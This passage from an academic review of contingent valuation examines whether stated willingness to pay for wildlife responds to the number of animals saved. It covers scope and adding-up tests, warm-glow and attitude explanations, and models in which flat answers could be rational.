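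Two of the 31 are Carson's reanalyses of studies that Exxon sponsored. One is of the think-aloud version of the bird study. In the other, Diamond, Hausman and colleagues had asked about protecting three wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres, and found no significant difference in WTP. Their test ignored the order of the areas by size. When Carson and Flores fitted a line through the answers, WTP rose significantly with acreage, and the data were consistent with a proportional increase. The correction is fair, but three areas that differ in much besides size are weak evidence of proportionality. The same study also found that respondents would pay about $29 to protect the Selway-Bitterroot wilderness and $79 to protect all 57 areas in the region, of which Selway-Bitterroot made up about a tenth by acreage. The difference was highly significant and implies an elasticity of about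 0.44.

Carson also gave indirect evidence against the claim that people give much the same figure whatever a survey asks about. Average WTP ranged from $0.65 for a plan to let Florida anglers catch more pompano to $5,000 for an arthritis treatment. Across 616 comparisons between stated values and estimates based on people's behaviour, the correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98. These comparisons necessarily involved goods people use, so they do not show whether respondents would distinguish between 300 and 3,000 whales they will never see.

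The list shows that scope insensitivity is not inevitable, but not how common it is, because researchers may be less likely to publish a survey that fails a scope test, or may revise it until it passes. Carson describes a pilot survey about toxic chemicals in fish that found no difference between a complete and a partial information programme, and a clearer version that later found one. The revision may have removed a real misunderstanding, but it may also have made the difference being tested more conspicuous to respondents. Some of the studies on the list also failed at the top of the range. People in Kentucky would pay less to preserve all the state's horse farms than to preserve 75 per cent of them, perhaps because they did not believe that anyone could save them all.

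Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001), in *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, count the evidence in Carson's review differently, as 22 studies with four clear failures and two mixed results. They find even this rate troubling, and ask what would become of the theory of gravity if one rock in five fell upwards. But a failure need not mean that a respondent's preferences are incoherent. Heberlein and colleagues suggest that people may know a part better than the whole, or like it more. Someone who welcomes 300 wolves, for example, might well think 800 too many. Heberlein's team designed a survey in northern Wisconsin to look for such cases, asking the same people to value populations of 300 and 800 wolves in interviews two weeks apart.

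### Tests on endangered species

Carson's list includes few tests on endangered animals. In one, WTP varied with the probability that sea turtles would die out in North Carolina. In another, respondents distinguished between policies for the northern spotted owl and its old-growth forest. He also lists a 1993 study by Veisten and colleagues of environmental programmes in Norway, including the protection of forest biodiversity. The Norwegian evidence later became less favourable. Boyle cites a 2004 paper by Veisten and colleagues, on scope insensitivity in the valuation of complex environmental goods, as a sign that scope effects remained difficult to establish.

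*Testing for robustness of dichotomous choice contingent valuation willingness to pay estimates* covered several endangered fish and wildlife species in the United States. It compared a comprehensive programme with part of it, using both separate groups (an external test) and pairs of answers from the same people (an internal test). The separate groups passed the scope test and the paired answers failed, even though the analysis allowed for the link between one person's two votes. This is the opposite of the usual pattern, and it shows that external tests, though stricter in principle, are not always harder to pass. The study also found some evidence that the order of the questions mattered. Someone who has just voted to pay for one programme may feel that they have done their share and vote no on the next, which would weaken an internal test.

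The most detailed test on endangered species is a 2011 choice experiment about the Puget Sound Chinook salmon, the smalltooth sawfish and the Hawaiian monk seal. Separate groups considered programmes that differed in how many of the three species they would protect and how far each would recover. In most of the 46 external scope tests, people were willing to pay more for more protection. The failures were consistent with each further improvement in a species' condition adding less value than the one before. Further analysis suggested that willingness to pay might be proportional to the number of species.

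The 46 tests came from one survey, so they are not independent. Choice experiments also make differences easier to notice, because each respondent compares several options even when separate groups see different species. Boyle cites a study by Foster and Mourato that found more sensitivity to scope in a choice experiment than in a parallel contingent valuation survey. He also warns that choice experiments may overstate what people would pay by more than contingent valuation does.

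Species may also be easier to count than animals. A person can think of the salmon, the sawfish and the seal as three separate things to save, whereas 2,000 and 200,000 ducks may both bring to mind a large flock. The proportional result is compatible with the bird study, because people might pay three times as much to save three species as to save one, but almost nothing extra to save ten times as many animals of the same species.

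### How large a rise should count

A survey usually passes a scope test if WTP is significantly higher for the larger amount, and significance depends heavily on the number of respondents. If 10,000 people in each group had answered the bird questionnaire, with the same means and spread of answers, the $8 difference between 2,000 and 200,000 birds would have been highly significant. The survey would have passed, but its scope elasticity would still have been 0.02. A survey with only 30 people in each group might fail even if WTP rose by half.

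Desvousges, Mathews and Train drew attention to this weakness in 2012. They pointed out that the NOAA panel had objected to "inadequate" responsiveness, which suggests that a detectable difference is not enough. They proposed criteria for judging whether a difference is large enough, and Chapman and colleagues, including Hanemann and Bishop, published a critical reply. The economist John Whitehead proposed using scope elasticity to judge whether the response is plausible. This separates the size of the response from the size of the sample, but economic theory does not determine how high the elasticity should be. If additional whales add little value, a low elasticity may describe people's preferences correctly.

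The adding-up test avoids that difficulty. Suppose that there will be no whales without a programme. Let *W₁* be a person's WTP for 300 whales, and let *W₂* be their WTP for another 300 once they have the first 300 and have paid *W₁*. By the definition of WTP,

*v*(*M* − *W₁* − *W₂*, 600) = *v*(*M* − *W₁*, 300) = *v*(*M*, 0).

The person is therefore just as well off paying *W₁* + *W₂* for 600 whales as paying nothing and having none, so *W₁* + *W₂* must equal their WTP for all 600. This holds however quickly the value of additional whales declines. Suppose one group would pay $40 for the first 300 whales, a second would pay $38 for the next 300, and a third would pay $42 for all 600. These answers fail the adding-up test because $40 + $38 is $78, not $42. They could still pass an ordinary scope test, since $42 is more than $40.

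The test is hard to carry out because the second group has to imagine that it already has 300 whales and has paid for them. Someone who doubts that the first 300 are safe may value all 600 by mistake. The researchers must also decide how much the first payment should affect the second, although the effect should be slight for sums this small.

Diamond and Hausman considered adding-up tests essential, and wrote in 1994 that they knew of no survey that had passed one. Carson objects that the versions proposed so far depended on strong extra assumptions. When Diamond applied such a test to the bird study, he in effect assumed that people would value preventing a number of birds from dying in oil as much as adding the same number to the population. Hanemann and others pointed out that people may well care how the birds die. Their objection applies to Diamond's assumption, but not to a survey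 in which people value each part directly and the cause of death stays the same.

The table compares the size of the response in several of these studies, together with the survey of Californians about grey whales.

| Comparison | Increase in amount | Change in WTP | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, original survey | 100 times | $80 to $88 | 0.02 |
| Birds, think-aloud survey as reanalysed | 100 times | About doubled | 0.15 |
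| Grey whales, households | 2 times | $23.65 to $26.53 | 0.17 |
| Grey whales, visitors | 2 times | Up 19% | 0.25 |
| One wilderness area and all 57 | About 10 times | $29 to $79 | 0.44 |
| Number of endangered species | Up to 3 times | Possibly proportional | About 1 |

These studies are not a representative sample and used different methods, so averaging their elasticities would mean little. However, all four comparisons that varied the number of animals within a population have elasticities of 0.25 or less. The higher figures come from comparisons in which people could count separate places or species. The elasticity of 0.87 in Richardson and Loomis's pooled model is weaker evidence because it comes from comparing different surveys.

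On balance, the tests show that survey answers can respond to scope, but they give much less support to the assumption that WTP rises in proportion to the number of animals saved. Analysts make this assumption whenever they calculate a value per animal and multiply it by the number of animals. In the bird study, dividing mean WTP by the number of birds gives 4 cents a bird in the smallest programme and 0.04 cents in the largest. If a court used the 4-cent figure to price the loss of 200,000 birds, it would arrive at $8,000 a year for each household, about ninety times what respondents said they would pay when asked about that number directly.

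## Experiments on warm glow and moral satisfaction

People in the bird study offered about $80 a year whether the nets would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. They may have been paying for warm glow, the satisfaction of giving, which need not depend on what the gift achieves. They may also have enjoyed feeling generous because they wouldn't actually have to pay. Or the $80 may have been a rating of how strongly they felt about birds dying in oil, like a score of 8 out of 10, rather than a price. A related idea is that vivid images lead people to answer from feeling and ignore numbers they would otherwise use. These explanations make different predictions.

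| Explanation | Effect of saving more animals | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Warm glow from giving | None for people who care only about giving, some for others | Weaker if people pay through a tax |
| Good feelings at no cost | Little or none | Disappears when people spend real money on themselves |
| Expressed attitude | Little, unless the number stands out | Dollars and rating scales rank causes alike |
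| Answering from feeling | Little beyond the first animal | Numbers matter more when the presentation is dry |

### Andreoni's model of giving

The economist James Andreoni developed his model of warm glow to explain donations to charity. Earlier theory assumed that donors cared only about the total amount their cause received. It therefore predicted that if the government taxed a donor $10 and spent it on the donor's favourite cause, the donor would give $10 less. Private giving does not fall by that much. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), Andreoni argues that people may also give because of social pressure, guilt, sympathy or the desire for a warm glow.

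In the model, a person's utility depends on their own consumption *x*, the total amount of the public good *Q*, and their own gift *g*:

*U* = *U*(*x*, *Q*, *g*).

Suppose the public good is the number of whales saved. The person has an income of *M*, other people's gifts save *Q₀* whales, and each dollar the person gives saves *a* more. Then *x* = *M* − *g* and *Q* = *Q₀* + *ag*. The person keeps giving until another dollar would do as much for their utility if they spent it on themselves:

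∂*U*/∂*x* = *a*(∂*U*/∂*Q*) + ∂*U*/∂*g*.

Andreoni calls someone who cares only about the act of giving a pure egoist. For this person, ∂*U*/∂*Q* is zero, so *a* drops out of the equation and they give the same amount whether a dollar saves one whale or a thousand. A pure altruist cares only about the whales, so ∂*U*/∂*g* is zero. An impure altruist cares about both the whales and the act of giving.

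Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, concludes from this model that warm glow seldom explains a failed scope test. Only pure egoists would pay the same for any number of whales, so average willingness to pay (WTP) should rise if some respondents are impure altruists. I agree that it should rise, but the rise could be small. Suppose someone values the act of paying at $38, saving 300 whales at $2, and saving 3,000 whales at $20. The value they place on the whales is proportional to the number saved, but their total WTP rises only from $40 to $58, a scope elasticity of 0.16. A survey with a few hundred people in each group could fail to detect a rise of that size.

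### Kahneman and Knetsch's nested goods

In *Valuing public goods*, Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) brought warm glow into the dispute over contingent valuation. They surveyed residents of the Vancouver area by telephone. Group 1 valued a broad package of environmental services, including wildlife protection, clean air and disaster preparedness. They then said how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that share should go to rescue equipment and trained personnel. Group 2 started with disaster preparedness, and Group 3 valued only the equipment and personnel.

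| Good | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

The opening figures of $136, $152 and $123 are close, and the medians did not differ significantly, even though Group 1 was valuing everything the other groups valued and much more. Respondents valued the same rescue equipment and personnel at $123 on their own but at $14 as part of the broad package. This pattern is called an embedding effect.

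Kahneman and Knetsch also asked some people how much they would pay towards various causes, and others how much moral satisfaction they would get from contributing. The satisfaction ratings predicted the ranking of the causes by WTP. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that respondents were buying moral satisfaction, and that their stated WTP did not measure the economic value of the goods.

The $14 is less surprising given that Group 1 had to divide a sum it had already named. The package listed seven services, so an equal split would have given disaster preparedness about $19. It is harder to explain why the whole package attracted no more money than disaster preparedness did alone.

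The economist V. Kerry Smith blamed poor survey technique and also offered standard economic explanations. Someone who has just agreed to pay for seven services has less money left, and may need each one less because the others partly replace it. Carson likewise notes that "embedding" now refers to several patterns, some of which economic theory predicts. Morrison later found embedding in a national survey and removed it by isolating the components of an economic model of the answers.

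Kahneman and Knetsch defended their conclusions in a reply, *Contingent valuation and the value of public goods*. Kahneman returned to the economic explanations with Ritov and Schkade in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (1999). They argue that the sums are too small for loss of income to matter. Several studies had also found that reminding people of substitutes hardly changed their answers. They also argue that if substitution were the cause, cleaning a few lakes in Ontario would satisfy the public's demand for clean lakes, which would favour polluters. The evidence about reminders is stronger than this last argument, because an explanation can have unwelcome implications and still be true.

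Harrison (1992), in *Valuing public goods with the contingent valuation method*, also criticised the Vancouver study, and the psychologist Carol Nickerson commented on his critique a year later. Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, re-examined the moral-satisfaction hypothesis. She pointed out that a correlation between group averages need not hold for individuals, because a few people with extreme answers can dominate an average. Kahneman and colleagues reply that researchers can check for this, for example by standardising each person's answers, and that this problem did not explain their own later results.

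### Embedding in purchases of private goods

Bishop distinguishes Andreoni's warm glow from what he calls the good feelings hypothesis. Donors give up money for a warm glow, so Bishop would count that satisfaction as part of their WTP. Critics of contingent valuation such as Diamond and Hausman often seem to mean the latter, that respondents feel virtuous for naming a large sum they will never have to pay. Bishop objects that no economic theory supports this hypothesis. However, *Self-image and valuation of moral goods* models people as getting utility from seeing themselves as morally good, and uses this to explain much of the gap between stated and actual payments.

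If embedding comes from good feelings that people get for free, it should disappear when they spend real money on things for themselves. Bateman and colleagues tested this in 1997 with vouchers for a main course and a dessert at a local restaurant, and Clark and Friesen tested it in 2008 with orange juice, pens, correction tape and a disposable camera. In both experiments, the value people placed on an item still depended on whether they considered it alone or as part of a bundle. When Clark and Friesen ran a version in which the goods would go to charity, embedding disappeared, which is the opposite of what the good feelings hypothesis predicts. These results show that embedding can occur without such feelings, though two laboratory studies of cheap goods do not prove that surveys about wildlife are free of them.

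The form of payment offers another test of warm glow, because paying a tax is not making a gift. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, published in *Psychological Science*, applied a psychological model of altruism in which people help when they feel responsible for preventing harm. The model explained stated WTP for environmental quality except when people would pay through a tax. Bishop cites an experiment by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston that found no warm glow from paying taxes. This evidence makes warm glow a weak explanation of the bird study, because people there would have paid through higher prices for oil products, which hardly feels like donating.

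### Dollar answers as attitudes

According to Kahneman and colleagues, WTP answers express an attitude, meaning a favourable or unfavourable evaluation that people can also express in words or ratings. When a question concerns many similar things, people evaluate a typical example, or prototype. In the bird study this might be an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil. The image is the same whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds die, so people give nearly the same answers.

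Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, tested whether answers to different questions reflect the same attitude. They gave 1,441 visitors to the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, short headlines about 37 problems, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon. Some visitors said what they would pay towards a solution. Others rated their political support for it, the problem's importance, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The ranking of problems by willingness to pay correlated as strongly with the ranking by political support as with the ranking by satisfaction (0.84 for both), and its correlation with the ranking by importance was 0.76.

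This result weakens Kahneman and Knetsch's argument that satisfaction ratings reveal what people are buying. Political support predicted WTP as well as satisfaction ratings did, but that doesn't mean respondents were buying political support. The simpler interpretation is that people like some causes more than others, and their answers to every question reflect this.

People who see only a headline have little except their feelings on which to base an answer. Payne and colleagues therefore asked 190 people to complete five surveys of realistic length, three of them about wolves, salmon and migratory waterfowl. Participants gave their WTP and their ratings in sessions two weeks apart, and the correlations between the WTP and rating rankings of the five topics ranged from 0.67 to 1.00. This supports the earlier finding, although five topics are few for a ranking.

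The attitude account also applies to cases where moral satisfaction is an unlikely motive, because respondents could presumably expect to benefit themselves. In a British survey, WTP for a programme to reduce road injuries rose by only 29 per cent when the number of injuries prevented tripled. In an American survey, WTP to reduce the risk from chlorinated drinking water rose about fourfold when the risk rose 600-fold. The scope elasticities are 0.23 and 0.22, in the same range as those for whales.

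Kahneman and colleagues accept that people notice numbers when a study draws attention to them. In unpublished work, Kahneman and Ritov told people that the population of a species in a coastal preserve had fallen by a given percentage. Respondents then decided how much of a $40 contribution to a general environmental fund to redirect to that species. They redirected more for popular species and for steeper declines, but the two effects were additive, so a steeper decline added about as many dollars for an unpopular species as for a popular one. If respondents were valuing the animals saved, and cared more about each animal of a popular species, a steeper decline should have added more for the popular species.

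Attitudes also depend on what a problem is compared with. Kahneman and colleagues asked 100 museum visitors about damage to coral reefs and about a rise in multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly. Among people who rated a problem before seeing the other one, mean expected satisfaction from contributing was 3.54 for the reefs and 2.84 for the cancer. Among those who had already seen the other problem, the means were 3.24 and 4.18. People seem to have judged the reefs against other environmental problems until they had the more serious problem of cancer to compare them with. In a second study, stated payments did not reverse this way, but the gap in favour of the cancer widened from $24 to $50.

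This account also casts doubt on the idea that WTP responds adequately to the number of species. Carson and colleagues had found higher WTP to restore two birds (the peregrine falcon and the bald eagle) and two fish (the white croaker and the kelp bass) harmed by the pesticide DDT near Los Angeles than to restore the fish alone. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people value a mixed list at little more than its most important member. The survey cannot rule out that WTP for the birds alone would have been nearly as high as for all four species, because no group valued only the birds.

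The attitude account is hard to refute with an ordinary scope test, because it allows some response to numbers without specifying how much. The adding-up test is stricter, and Kahneman and colleagues write that it would be a "major surprise" if stated payments reliably passed it.

### One panda or four

The influence of feeling on valuation may depend on how the animals are presented. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) distinguish valuation by feeling from valuation by calculation in *Music, pandas, and muggers*. In one experiment, people considered donating to save either one panda or four, with each panda represented by a picture for some people and a dot for others. People who saw dots offered more for four pandas than for one, while those who saw pictures offered about the same for either number.

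Hsee and Rottenstreich conclude that when people rely on feeling, the value they assign jumps as the number goes from zero to one and then stays almost flat. When they calculate, it rises more steadily. Pure warm glow does not explain the difference, because someone who cared only about giving would ignore the number of pandas in either format. But an increase from one panda to four is small compared with the hundredfold range in the bird study, and calculation might also fail when the numbers are too large to picture.

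Feldman and Tam (2021), in *Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) replication & extension*, repeated another of the experiments, which compared music books with cash. They again found that the amount mattered less for the books, which people have feelings about, than for the cash. The effect was small, explaining about 1 per cent of the variation in answers, compared with 2 per cent in Hsee and Rottenstreich's original. An online atlas of replications lists the project's outcome as mixed. The books and cash result supports the general distinction between feeling and calculation, but the experiment did not test whether pictures of endangered animals make people ignore numbers.

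### Subtracting warm glow in Portugal

Nunes and Schokkaert (2001), in *Warm Glow and Embedding in Contingent Valuation*, tried to measure warm glow and remove it from WTP. Their team interviewed 1,678 people across Portugal about protecting the Alentejo Natural Park from commercial tourism. Separate groups valued the protection of its wilderness areas, its recreation areas, or both. Respondents also said how far they agreed with 26 statements. Some concerned existence value, such as worrying about the extinction of otters that one's family might never see. Others concerned warm glow, such as being happy with oneself after giving to a national fundraising campaign.

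A factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that tend to attract similar answers, gave each person a score for use, existence and warm glow. Nunes and Schokkaert then fitted

ln WTP = *b* + *δ*ᵤ*U* + *δ*ₑ*E* + *δ*𝓌*W*,

where *U*, *E* and *W* are the three scores and *b* stands for income, age and other characteristics. To estimate what they called "dry" WTP, they replaced everyone's *W* with the score of an imaginary Mr Scrooge who gets no pleasure from giving. In a later version of the paper, *Identifying the warm glow effect in contingent valuation*, they call it "cold" WTP.

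| Area protected | Mean WTP in escudos | Increase in WTP for one standard deviation more warm glow | Mean without warm glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilderness | 9,600 | 71% | 3,500 |
| Recreation | 7,200 | 57% | 2,700 |
| Both | 9,300 | 27% | 6,000 |

The original answers failed the scope test, since people would pay no more for both areas than for the wilderness alone. The dry figures passed it, and they also passed an adding-up test, because 3,500 plus 2,700 is close to 6,000. If this result is right, warm glow had masked a normal response to scope in the original answers.

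However, the correction depends on a difference in how strongly warm glow affects WTP. The effect appears to be weaker for both areas together than for either one alone, but Nunes and Schokkaert found no significant difference between the three effects. If the effects were equal, removing warm glow would reduce all three means by about the same percentage, and the dry figures would fail the scope test as the original ones did.

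The warm glow score may also measure more than warm glow. It gives weight to statements about finding it hard to turn away beggars and about supporting good causes such as environmental protection. People who agree with these statements may care more about others, in which case setting their score to Mr Scrooge's removes some real concern along with the satisfaction. Respondents who would pay through a donation offered no more than those who would pay a tax, and about 31 per cent less for the recreation areas, although one would expect warm glow to make offers higher for donations. Nunes and Schokkaert call their scope and adding-up results provisional.

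### Warm glow and concern for the species

Bishop describes two hypothetical cases involving grizzly bears that would separate the motives more directly. In one, a person is not allowed to donate, but a stranger gives the same amount in their place. What the person would pay for this reflects their concern for the bears. In the other, the person donates but a stranger withdraws an equal gift, so the bears gain nothing. What the person would pay for this reflects warm glow. A researcher could build surveys around both cases, although respondents might find the stranger implausible.

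Most people probably give both for the satisfaction of giving and out of concern for the whales. Carpenter used a fundraising experiment to estimate the strength of warm glow and concluded that it was unlikely to be the only important factor in the decision to give. The satisfaction may also come from the concern. People seldom feel pleased at having helped something they don't care about, so subtracting a donor's pleasure from their WTP could understate how much they care about the whales.

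Even with a perfect measure of warm glow, economists would have to decide whether to count it as a benefit. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) studied choices that themselves cause guilt, pride or anxiety, and found that standard methods of inferring welfare from such choices give misleading results. Someone might pay $40 for the whales mainly to avoid the guilt of refusing, and be better off if nobody had asked. The $40 would then overstate what they gain from the programme, even if they also want the whales to survive.

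## When indifference to numbers is rational

Offering the same sum for 300 whales as for 3,000 is a mistake only if the other 2,700 whales should matter to the person paying. Someone who wants blue whales to exist, but has no particular concern for each whale, may have nearly everything they want once the population is safe. On this view, survey answers that barely change with the number of whales can accurately reflect what people value.

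### The persistence model

Let *n* be the number of whales, *s*(*n*) the probability that a population of that size survives, *A* the value a household places on certain survival, and *b* the value it places on each whale apart from any effect on survival. The household's total value is then

value = *A* × *s*(*n*) + *b* × *n*.

Its willingness to pay (WTP) for a programme that raises the population from *n₀* to *n₁* is the difference between two such values:

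WTP = *A*[*s*(*n₁*) − *s*(*n₀*)] + *b*(*n₁* − *n₀*).

This ignores the payment's effect on the household's other spending, which is small when the payment is small. Suppose *A* is $40, *b* is a tenth of a cent, and the chances of survival are as follows.

| Whales | Chance of survival | Value of survival | Value of individual whales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 50 | 10% | $4.00 | $0.05 | $4.05 |
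| 150 | 50% | $20.00 | $0.15 | $20.15 |
| 300 | 95% | $38.00 | $0.30 | $38.30 |
| 3,000 | 100% | $40.00 | $3.00 | $43.00 |

If the whales will die out without a programme, this household would pay $38.30 for 300 whales and $43.00 for 3,000. Its scope elasticity is 0.05, not much higher than in the bird study, yet its preferences are consistent. It would also pass an adding-up test, because it would pay $4.70 for the other 2,700 whales once the first 300 were secure.

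Under the model, WTP should barely change with numbers once a species is safe, but it should rise steeply near the minimum viable population, the smallest one with a good chance of lasting. In that range, the step from 150 to 300 whales is worth $18.15. WTP should also rise with the number of species saved, because each has its own *A*.

Stating the same willingness to pay for both populations is rational in this model only if the respondent knows that both are safe. Someone who doesn't know whether 300 whales is enough should pay more for 3,000 as insurance.

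### How the predictions compare with the surveys

The clearest support for the first prediction comes from Sweden, where Fredman (2000), in *Environmental valuation and policy*, used contingent valuation to estimate the benefits of preserving the endangered white-backed woodpecker. People placed no positive value on a denser population. Fredman took this as a sign of existence value and explained it with the idea of a minimum viable population. Kontoleon and Swanson's study of the giant panda also fits the prediction. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, report that WTP in that study was $0.72 a hectare for the first five hectares of land, and that an additional hectare was worth virtually nothing by 200 hectares.

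Other evidence suggests that people want more than survival. *Valuation of wildlife populations above survival* reports a choice experiment in which Danes traded larger populations of endangered species and of general wildlife against income tax and limits on recreational access. The survival of endangered species appeared especially important to them, but they also placed considerable value on moderate improvements for wildlife in general. In the model, *b* would therefore have to be more than negligible for some people. Some of them may hope to see the animals, in which case the extra value isn't existence value.

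The evidence for the steep rise near extinction is indirect. Most of the meta-analyses found higher WTP for species in greater danger, and the survey about sea turtles in North Carolina found that WTP varied with the probability of extinction. Both results are consistent with a steep rise, but a proper test would require asking separate groups about populations on either side of a known threshold. Comparing surveys of different species is a poor substitute.

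Whether the survey of Californians about grey whales supports the model depends on how safe respondents thought the whales were. Households would pay $23.65 for a 50 per cent increase in the population and only $2.88 more for a 100 per cent increase. The model predicts this result if they thought the smaller increase would make an endangered whale safe. If they thought the whales were already safe, the model predicts that they would pay little for either increase, but twice as much for the larger one.

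The third prediction fits the evidence for short lists of species, since people's WTP for salmon, sawfish and monk seals may have been proportional to the number of species protected. Evidence from longer lists, such as the Canadian survey of new parks discussed below, is less favourable.

If the model is right, a large total WTP is a poor guide to how many animals a government should aim for. *The Ghost of Extinction* argues that a large annual WTP to protect a species does not settle how to manage its habitat. Fredman also compared taxes with limits on quantity as ways to protect an endangered species when the cost is uncertain. The best policy was a limit set at the minimum viable population, and choosing the wrong instrument could lead to extinction.

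### Payments when no species is at risk

The persistence model cannot explain the bird study, the best-known case in which WTP barely changed with the number of animals saved. The nets would have saved at most about 2 per cent of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl each year, so nothing in the questionnaire suggested that the birds would die out without the nets. If the chance of survival is the same either way, the term containing *A* disappears and WTP is *b* times the number of birds saved. The model therefore predicts small payments that rise in proportion to the number saved, but respondents offered large and almost equal amounts.

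No single value of *b* fits both the $80 offered for the smallest programme and the $8 rise between the smallest and largest programmes. The table shows a different value for each.

| Deaths prevented each year | Predicted WTP if *b* is 0.004 cents | Predicted WTP if *b* is 4 cents | Mean stated WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $0.08 | $80 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $0.80 | $800 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $8 | $8,000 | $88 |

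The model could produce three equal payments of $80 if respondents believed that each programme would improve the birds' chance of survival by the same amount. If that amount were one percentage point, *A* would have to be $8,000, which is far more than households say they would pay to save any species. If it were 50 points, *A* would have to be only $160, but respondents would have had to believe that losing a small fraction of the birds put the whole population in grave danger.

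A better defence of the respondents' answers is that they may have cared about the ponds, which were the same in all three programmes, rather than the birds' survival. Someone who thinks it disgraceful for companies to leave pools of waste oil open to wildlife might pay $80 to end the practice, however many birds it kills. That preference is coherent, but it isn't about whether ducks continue to exist.

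### Diminishing value and bounded preferences

Economists have a more general defence that does not depend on extinction. In *The Case for Diminishing Marginal Existence Values*, Rollins and Lyke (1997) argue that scope tests give different results because they examine different parts of the same curve. If each addition to a good is worth less than the one before, a survey of small amounts will find that willingness to pay clearly rises with quantity, while a survey of large amounts may find no rise.

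Their derivation starts from the definition of WTP. Let *y* be the number of parks created, *M* the household's income and *U* its well-being. Then

*U*(*M* − WTP(*y*), *y*) = *U*(*M*, 0).

Differentiating both sides with respect to *y* gives

dWTP/d*y* = (∂*U*/∂*y*) / (∂*U*/∂*M*).

The dollar value of an additional park is the well-being it brings divided by the well-being that a dollar brings. This value is positive, so WTP rises with every park. Under the usual assumption that people value variety in what they consume, the value of an additional park shrinks as *y* grows, so the WTP curve flattens.

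Rollins and Lyke tested this with a mail survey about remote wilderness parks in Canada. Biologists had divided the country into 39 ecological regions, ten of which had no national park. Four of the ten were in the Northwest Territories, so far away that only 3 per cent of those who voted to create the parks thought they might ever visit. Respondents voted on a one-off surtax to create one, two, four or all ten of the missing parks.

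| New parks | WTP in Canadian dollars | 99 per cent confidence interval | Added value per additional park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $115 | $100 to $130 | $115 |
| 2 | $147 | $121 to $179 | $33 |
| 4 | $211 | $185 to $239 | $32 |
| 10 | $212 | $194 to $232 | $0.19 |

The response to scope was strong between one and four parks but undetectable between four and ten, so a researcher's conclusion would have depended on which numbers were compared. The last six parks together added $1.12, with a standard error of about $13, so only a much larger sample could distinguish their value from zero. In a parallel telephone survey they added about $34, which wasn't statistically significant either.

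The survey shows that people can respond to the amount of something they will never use. The sudden drop after the fourth park is harder to explain. Detailed descriptions covered only the four northern parks, but WTP for all ten was about the same whether or not people had seen the descriptions. Each park would have protected a different kind of ecosystem, so the persistence model predicts that WTP would keep rising. Perhaps people feel that a country with 33 of its 39 regions protected has done enough, or perhaps about $200 was the most they would give to parks.

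Rollins and Lyke suggest that the bird study may also have tested the flat end of the curve. This explains why the three answers were alike but makes their size more puzzling. On the flat part of a curve, an addition is worth almost nothing, as with the last six parks. Ducks were already abundant, so saving 2,000 more should have been worth a few cents, not $80. For a curve to fit the answers, the first 2,000 birds would have to be worth 4 cents each and the next 198,000 about a thousandth of that each, even though the population had hardly changed in between.

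Amiran and Hagen (2010), in *The Scope Trials*, give the most general version of the defence. They show that standard economic preferences can produce an arbitrarily small response to scope if they are "directionally bounded", which roughly means that more of the public good can raise well-being only up to a limit. For example, suppose that *n* whales are worth

$40 × *n* / (*n* + *h*),

where *h* is the number of whales that provides half the maximum value. If *h* is 30, the household would pay $3.24 more for 3,000 whales than for 300. If *h* is 3, it would pay only 36 cents more, and still smaller values of *h* make the difference as small as one likes.

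Amiran and Hagen conclude that failing a scope test is not enough reason to reject a survey, but that a small response is not always acceptable. In their view, whether it is acceptable depends on how far ordinary goods and the public good can replace each other. Lopes and Kipperberg explain that insensitivity should never arise if a large enough improvement in nature could make up for losing nearly all of one's ordinary consumption.

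The theorem shows that economic theory does not require a large response. But a theory that allows responses of almost any size gives little reason to believe that a given set of flat answers came from well-ordered preferences. The formula above also has the same problem as the persistence model, because a household with these preferences would pay almost nothing for 300 more whales if thousands were already safe.

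### Too many wolves

Asking people for their reasons is a more direct way to find out whether flat answers make sense. Heberlein and colleagues did this after their Wisconsin survey of 617 people with homes in a lake district. The survey covered wolves and three other local issues, including limits on spear fishing by Chippewa people. The courts had upheld the Chippewa's right to fish outside their reservation. Respondents valued a part and the whole of each issue in separate telephone interviews. The averages below come from the first interviews, in which each person valued only one of the two.

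| Issue | Part | WTP for the part | Whole | WTP for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water quality | One chain of lakes | $107 | All lakes in two counties | $260 |
| Spear fishing | One chain of lakes | $47 | All lakes in two counties | $102 |
| Wolves | 300 | $42 | 800 | $40 |
| Biodiversity | Two counties | $173 | All of northern Wisconsin | $125 |

Heberlein and colleagues think the wolf averages are nearly identical because most people saw little difference between 300 wolves and 800. About 42 per cent would pay nothing for either population. The researchers report that those who did see a difference generally thought 800 less desirable. One respondent, who offered $500 for 300 wolves and only $100 for 800, expected the larger population to provoke a public backlash that would harm the wolves and their supporters. In the persistence model, *b* would be positive for this person up to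 some population and negative beyond it.

People who offered more for the lakes near their homes than for all the lakes together also had reasons. One, for example, felt more responsible for the water beside their own property. Heberlein and colleagues conclude that respondents often do not see the part as belonging to the whole, and that passing a scope test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a survey to be valid.

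Some of the interviews are less reassuring. A respondent who would pay $100 for either group of lakes explained that this was "our family's maximum amount" and had nothing to do with the cost of cleaning a lake. Another offered $30 for 300 wolves and $75 for 800, as a scope test requires, but admitted knowing very little about wolves. The researchers interviewed only 30 people, chosen to represent each pattern of answers, and people asked to explain an earlier answer may invent a reason for it. The interviews show that there can be sensible reasons for flat or falling answers, but not how common those reasons are.

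These reasons also depend on the case. Eight hundred wolves may kill livestock and frighten voters, but saving another duck from a pool of oil doesn't cause these problems.

### Fair shares and doubts about the larger programme

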